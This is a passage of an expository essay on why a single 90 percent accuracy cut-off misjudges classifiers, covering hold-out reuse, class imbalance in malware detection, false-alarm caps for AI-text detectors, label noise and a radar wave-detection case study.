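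The tester has to fix the number of cases beforehand, because someone who checks the score after every new label and stops at the first pass will pass too many classifiers. Fernández-Barrios and colleagues avoid this problem with confidence limits that remain valid whenever the tester stops.

The likely true accuracy also depends on what sort of classifiers people submit. Suppose the candidates' true accuracies average 86 percent, with a standard deviation of 3 points, and the test has 100 cases, which gives a standard error of about 3 points. Because the standard deviation and the standard error are about equal, the best guess for a candidate that scores 90 percent is halfway between 86 and 90, or 88 percent. With 1,000 cases, the best guess is about 89.6 percent.

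### How many periods

More cases from the same period don't help with differences between periods. If a classifier's true accuracy varies from year to year with a standard deviation of s, and a tester has n cases from each of k years, the standard error of the average score A is

√[s²/k + A(1 − A)/(kn)]

With s = 5 points, three years and 1,000 cases a year, this comes to 2.9 points. With 100,000 cases a year it is still 2.9 points, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from having only three years. The tester would need 25 years of data to reduce it to 1 point.

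This assumes that the tester knows the spread. If the tester has to estimate it from the same three scores and gets 5 points, the 95 percent margin of error for the average grows from about 6 points to about 12. The next year's score is also more uncertain than the average. Even with a known spread and no trend, an average of 90 over three years is compatible with anything from about 79 to 100 percent in the fourth.

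An average accuracy can hide a trend, as the area under time can for the malware detectors. A classifier that scores 97, 95, 91, 86 and 81 percent in five successive years averages 90, so it meets the cut-off. But its accuracy fell by 5 points in each of the last two years, and if that continues, it will score 76 percent the next year.

The average also depends on how the years are weighted. If the number of cases doubles every year, the declining classifier labels 85 percent of all cases correctly and fails the cut-off. A rule that specifies only "90 percent over five years" lets the developer choose whether to weight the years equally or by number of cases.

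### Repeated tries on the same hold-out

Suppose a developer tests 20 classifiers, each with a true accuracy of 88 percent, on 500 cases. Each has about a 9.3 percent chance of getting at least 450 right. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − (1 − 0.093)²⁰ ≈ 0.86

So the developer will have a "90 percent" classifier to show about 86 percent of the time, although none of them deserves to pass.

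A tester who knows how many classifiers were tried can raise the cut-off to compensate. A single classifier needs 462 correct labels out of 500 for 95 percent confidence that its true accuracy is above 90 percent. The best of 20 needs 469 for the same confidence.

Often only the developer knows how many tries there were. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that Meta had tested 27 private versions of its language models on Chatbot Arena before it released Llama 4. Chatbot Arena ranks models by users' votes, and it let some companies publish only their best result. Public contests can involve many more tries. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) notes that by 2024 the organisers of ARC, a reasoning test for AI, had reported about 10,000 scores on one private set of 100 tasks. If 10,000 independent classifiers with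 a true accuracy of 80 percent were each tested on 100 cases, about 57 would classify 90 or more correctly.

Counting the tries is not enough if the developer uses the results of one test to design the next classifier. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) demonstrated this with 10,000 training cases and 10,000 hold-out cases. Each case had 10,000 random attributes and a coin-flip label, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50 percent.

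Their imaginary analyst looks for attributes that correlate with the label in the training data, then checks each one on the hold-out set. The analyst keeps an attribute if its correlation has the same sign in both sets and is at least one standard deviation from zero in both. About 500 attributes pass by chance. The analyst then adds them up, reversing the sign of those with a negative correlation, and predicts the label from the sign of the total.

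This classifier was right on more than 63 percent of the hold-out cases. The selection of attributes explains the size of the error. The surviving attributes have an average correlation of about c = 0.015 with the hold-out labels, so a single attribute predicts the labels correctly about 50.6 percent of the time. But a classifier that sums k such attributes has an accuracy of roughly Φ(c√k), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For k = 500 this is Φ(0.34), or 63 percent. A hold-out of 10,000 cases normally has a margin of error of 1 percentage point, but here its estimate was off by 13 points.

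Dwork and colleagues proposed a *reusable hold-out* called Thresholdout, which limits what the analyst learns about the hold-out data. The analyst submits a classifier, and the program compares its training score with its hold-out score. If the two are close, the analyst sees only the training score. If they are far apart, the analyst sees the hold-out score with some random noise added. The program stops answering after it has given a fixed number of these noisy scores. In the experiment with random labels, Thresholdout prevented the false result. But Dwork and colleagues set the program to treat scores within about 4 points of each other as close, so a reported score could be off by that much. This is too imprecise to show whether a classifier reported at 91 percent is really above 90.

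Ordinary tuning seems to do much less damage. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 models and compared choosing the best of 30 settings on a separate validation set with choosing it on the test set itself. Choosing on the test set raised the reported accuracy by only 0.1 to 0.2 points for image classifiers on CIFAR-10, and by 0.2 to 2.8 points on three smaller language tasks. The ranking of the models hardly changed.

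This is reassuring for comparisons between models, but a cut-off applies to the score itself. A gain of 0.2 points matters only to a classifier just below the cut-off, while a gain of 2.8 points would lift one from 87.5 to over 90 percent. Fregonara and colleagues also drew their settings at random, and they note that methods that use earlier results to choose later settings could inflate scores more.

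The danger also grows with how much detail a test gives back. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) simulated deliberate attacks on four collections of language-model tests, with up to 32,768 submissions each. They compared the best reported score with its value on held-out data and recorded the gap that only a tenth of the trials exceeded. Averaged over the four collections, this gap was 4.1 points when the attacker saw only new records in the overall score, and 8.4 points when the attacker saw a separate score for each task. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often this problem occurs in ordinary development.

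### When calling everything harmless scores 90

A score of 90 percent can be no achievement at all if one class is much more common than the other. Drebin is a good example. Kan and colleagues report that the detector trained on apps from 2014 raised 3,201 false alarms and missed 13,251 malicious apps over the next 48 months. Monthly retraining needed labels for 201,490 later apps. Taking that number as the size of the test set, the estimated accuracy is

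1 − (3,201 + 13,251) / 201,490 ≈ 91.8 percent

The detector passes the 90 percent cut-off, but it missed nearly two thirds of the roughly 20,500 malicious apps, which made up about 10 percent of the test set. These estimates imply an F1 score of 0.47, which matches the reported figure, so the assumed size of the test set is probably close. A rule that calls every app harmless would have scored about 90 percent without catching any malware.

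To see how much a classifier contributes, a tester can calculate the share of this simple rule's errors that it removes. If B is the accuracy of always choosing the more common class, the share is

(A − B) / (1 − B)

Drebin makes about a fifth fewer errors than a baseline that always guesses the most common class. A classifier with 90 percent accuracy on two equally common classes makes four fifths fewer errors than that baseline, but one with 90 percent accuracy where 99 percent of cases are harmless makes more.

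Kan and colleagues also built a second version of Drebin, using their own 90 percent accuracy cut-off. They tried different shares of malware in the training data and looked for the best F1 score on the last four months of 2014, rejecting any version with an error rate above 10 percent. They chose 55 percent malware and retrained on the whole year. Over the following four years, this version raised 12,053 false alarms and missed 10,409 malicious apps. By the same estimate, its accuracy was 88.9 percent.

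The version that missed two thirds of the malware would therefore pass a 90 percent cut-off over the four years, while the version that missed half would fail. The second version caught 2,842 more malicious apps but raised 8,852 more false alarms, so it is the better detector for anyone who considers a miss more than about three times as bad as a false alarm.

The base rate also determines how far a user can trust an individual alarm. Suppose a classifier is right about 90 percent of the cases in each class. Its accuracy is then 90 percent whatever the base rate, but its precision varies enormously:

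| Share of positive cases | Accuracy of the classifier | Accuracy of always choosing the common class | Precision of the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 50% | 90% |
| 10% | 90% | 90% | 50% |
| 1% | 90% | 99% | 8% |

### Separate limits for separate errors

Accuracy is a particularly poor criterion when one kind of error is much worse than the other. A university that checks essays for AI-written text might tolerate missing some of it, but a false alarm means accusing an honest student. A detector that flags 10 percent of human essays and misses 10 percent of AI-written ones meets a 90 percent cut-off. If 10,000 honest students each submitted one essay, it would wrongly flag 1,000 of them.

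*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) proposes a *policy cap* instead. The university first decides the largest share of human texts it is willing to flag, such as 0.5 percent. The tester then adjusts each detector's decision threshold until the detector stays within that limit, and compares how much AI-written text each one catches. Jabarian and Imas tested three commercial detectors and an open-source one on 1,992 passages, which ranged from news articles to résumés. Only Pangram met the 0.5 percent cap while detecting AI-written text accurately. With that cap, at most 50 of the 10,000 honest students would face a false accusation.

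Verifying a strict cap on the false-alarm rate requires a large test. To be 95 percent confident that the rate is below 0.5 percent, a tester needs about 600 human-written texts with no false alarms.

The cap may also fail on other kinds of writing. In *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026), a study of Kazakh text, a simple detector's threshold gave false alarms on 1 percent of the human passages used to set it, but on 2.2 percent of unseen human passages. That was about twice the intended rate, even though the detector still ranked texts well, with an AUC of 0.979.

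People also have to agree on what counts as a false alarm. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) took scientific abstracts from 2013 to 2015 and had AI lightly edit them. Pangram flagged 64 percent of the edited abstracts, and GPTZero, another commercial detector, flagged 38 percent. Those are terrible false-alarm rates if the university allows AI editing, but not if it forbids such editing. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found low false-alarm rates on essays submitted before ChatGPT came out, when only the verdict "AI" counted as an alarm. GPTZero's rate was about ten times as high when the researchers also counted the verdict "mixed" and accepted less confident verdicts.

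### When a good classifier fails

A score below 90 percent can be misleading too, because the test labels may be wrong. Suppose there are two classes and a share e of the labels is wrong at random. The classifier agrees with a label if both are right or both are wrong, so the measured accuracy M is

M = A(1 − e) + (1 − A)e

Solving for the true accuracy gives

A = (M − e) / (1 − 2e)

With 5 percent of the labels wrong, a measured accuracy of 90 percent means a true accuracy of 0.85 / 0.90, or about 94 percent. A classifier with a true accuracy of 92 percent would score about 88 percent and fail the cut-off. If 10 percent of the labels are wrong, even a perfect classifier scores no more than 90 percent.

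Errors of this size are plausible. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) estimated that an average of at least 3.3 percent of the test labels were wrong across ten widely used datasets.

The correction works only if the label errors are unrelated to the classifier's errors. If the same annotators labelled the training and test data, the classifier may have learned their mistakes. If it repeats all of them and 5 percent of the test labels are wrong, a measured accuracy of 90 percent means a true accuracy of 85 percent, rather than the 94 percent the correction gives. To check whether the errors are related, the tester can have experts relabel a random sample of the test cases, including some where the classifier and the label agree.

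The task may also be too hard for any classifier to reach 90 percent. In the bank example, even a fresh classifier got only 86 percent of complaints right, so failing the old one would not have led the bank to a better one. Schnaubelt's share-price models were right about 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing, and such a small advantage may still make money for an investor.

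### A ranking that held and a threshold that did not

The radar system studied by Pinelo and colleagues has most of these problems. It detects internal solitary waves, which travel below the ocean surface and leave bands of rough and smooth water above them. The classifier scores each radar image, and experts confirm or reject the images that score above the decision threshold. Only about one image in 20 shows such a wave. The experts have little time, so a false alarm is a worse error than a missed wave.

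The previous classifier shows how much the base rate can matter. Its precision was 0.79 on test data with equal numbers of images with and without waves, but only 0.19 in use at the same threshold.

For the new classifier, the researchers set aside 30,740 images with a realistic share of waves. They fixed the decision threshold on other data and scored the set-aside images only once. They then checked the classifier twice more at the same threshold. The first check used 11,843 images that experts had last reviewed after the researchers fixed the dataset, in a window of only about ten days. The second used 41,906 expert-reviewed images from live use between 22 July and 28 August 2026. The accuracies in the table are calculated from the reported counts and rates.

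| | Sealed test | Later check | Live use |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.993 | 0.987 | 0.933 |
| Precision | 0.927 | 0.810 | 0.794 |
| Accuracy | 98.8% | about 98% | about 90.6% |

The AUC hardly changed in the later check, but the share of wave-free images that the classifier flagged tripled, from 0.34 to 1.0 percent. Both can be true because waves are rare. Among 2,000 images, about 100 show a wave. False alarms among the other 1,900 rose from 6 or 7 to 19, which is still a negligible share. But the classifier correctly flags only about 80 waves, so 19 false alarms lower precision from 93 to 81 percent.

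Pinelo and colleagues found that a measure of precision averaged over all thresholds also fell, from 0.944 to 0.890, so the ranking had become worse among the highest scores, where it matters most. The AUC dropped in live use as well. The loss of precision was therefore not due only to all the scores rising by the same amount, which a higher threshold would have corrected. The researchers recommend regularly checking the threshold against recent images, but changing the threshold can't improve the ranking.

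A 90 percent accuracy mark would have caught none of this. The classifier passes it in all three columns, even in live use, where it missed a third of the waves. (The live figures describe the images that experts chose to review, which contain far more waves than the full stream, so they aren't directly comparable with the other two columns.)

The researchers set their own interim target, an F1 score of 0.90. The new classifier met it with 0.904 on test data with equal numbers of each class, but the same classifier at the same threshold fell short with 0.874 when the data had a realistic share of waves.

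### A better-specified criterion

A company can keep the advantages of a fixed mark and still avoid most of these problems by writing down more than one number in advance. Suppose it wants to use a malware detector for a year, about 10 percent of apps are malicious, and it considers a miss five times as costly as a false alarm. For any detector,

cost = false alarms + 5 × misses

Out of 1,000 apps, a rule that flags nothing misses 100, at a cost of 500. A rule that flags everything raises 900 false alarms, so flagging nothing is the cheaper of the two and serves as the baseline. The company's criterion might then look like this:

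| Part | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Test | One detector, scored once at a fixed threshold, on apps from the 12 months after the cut date, with 10 percent malware |
| Baseline and error costs | The detector costs at most half as much as flagging nothing |
| Lower confidence limit | The lower 95 percent limit for the saving is at least 50 percent |
| Worst period | The saving is at least 30 percent in every quarter |
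| Horizon | The pass applies to the next 12 months of use |
| Expiry date | The pass ends after those 12 months, or earlier if a monthly check fails |

The detector in the confusion table near the start, with 40 false alarms and 20 misses per 1,000 apps, costs 140 and saves 72 percent. Over their four years of later apps, the less accurate of the two versions of Drebin would have saved about 38 percent and the other about 32 percent, so both would have failed on average cost alone.

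The requirement for the worst quarter is looser than the one for the whole year because the lowest of several scores is partly due to chance. A classifier with a steady true accuracy of 92 percent, tested on 500 cases a month, would score below 90 percent in at least one month of the year about 43 percent of the time. A company that demanded 90 percent in every month would reject many classifiers that had not deteriorated.

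Which detector is better can depend on how long it will be used. The version of Drebin trained on 55 percent malware cost 29 percent less than the other in the first two years, but slightly more in the next two. A company that planned to replace its detector after two years should have preferred that version, but a company that planned to use its detector from 2014 into 2018 would have gained nothing from it in the later years.

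The expiry date is probably the easiest part to leave out, since the score from an old test stays the same even if the detector gets worse. An expiry date requires the company to test the detector on newer apps before continuing to use it, whereas without one, nobody retests it until someone notices that it has become worse.
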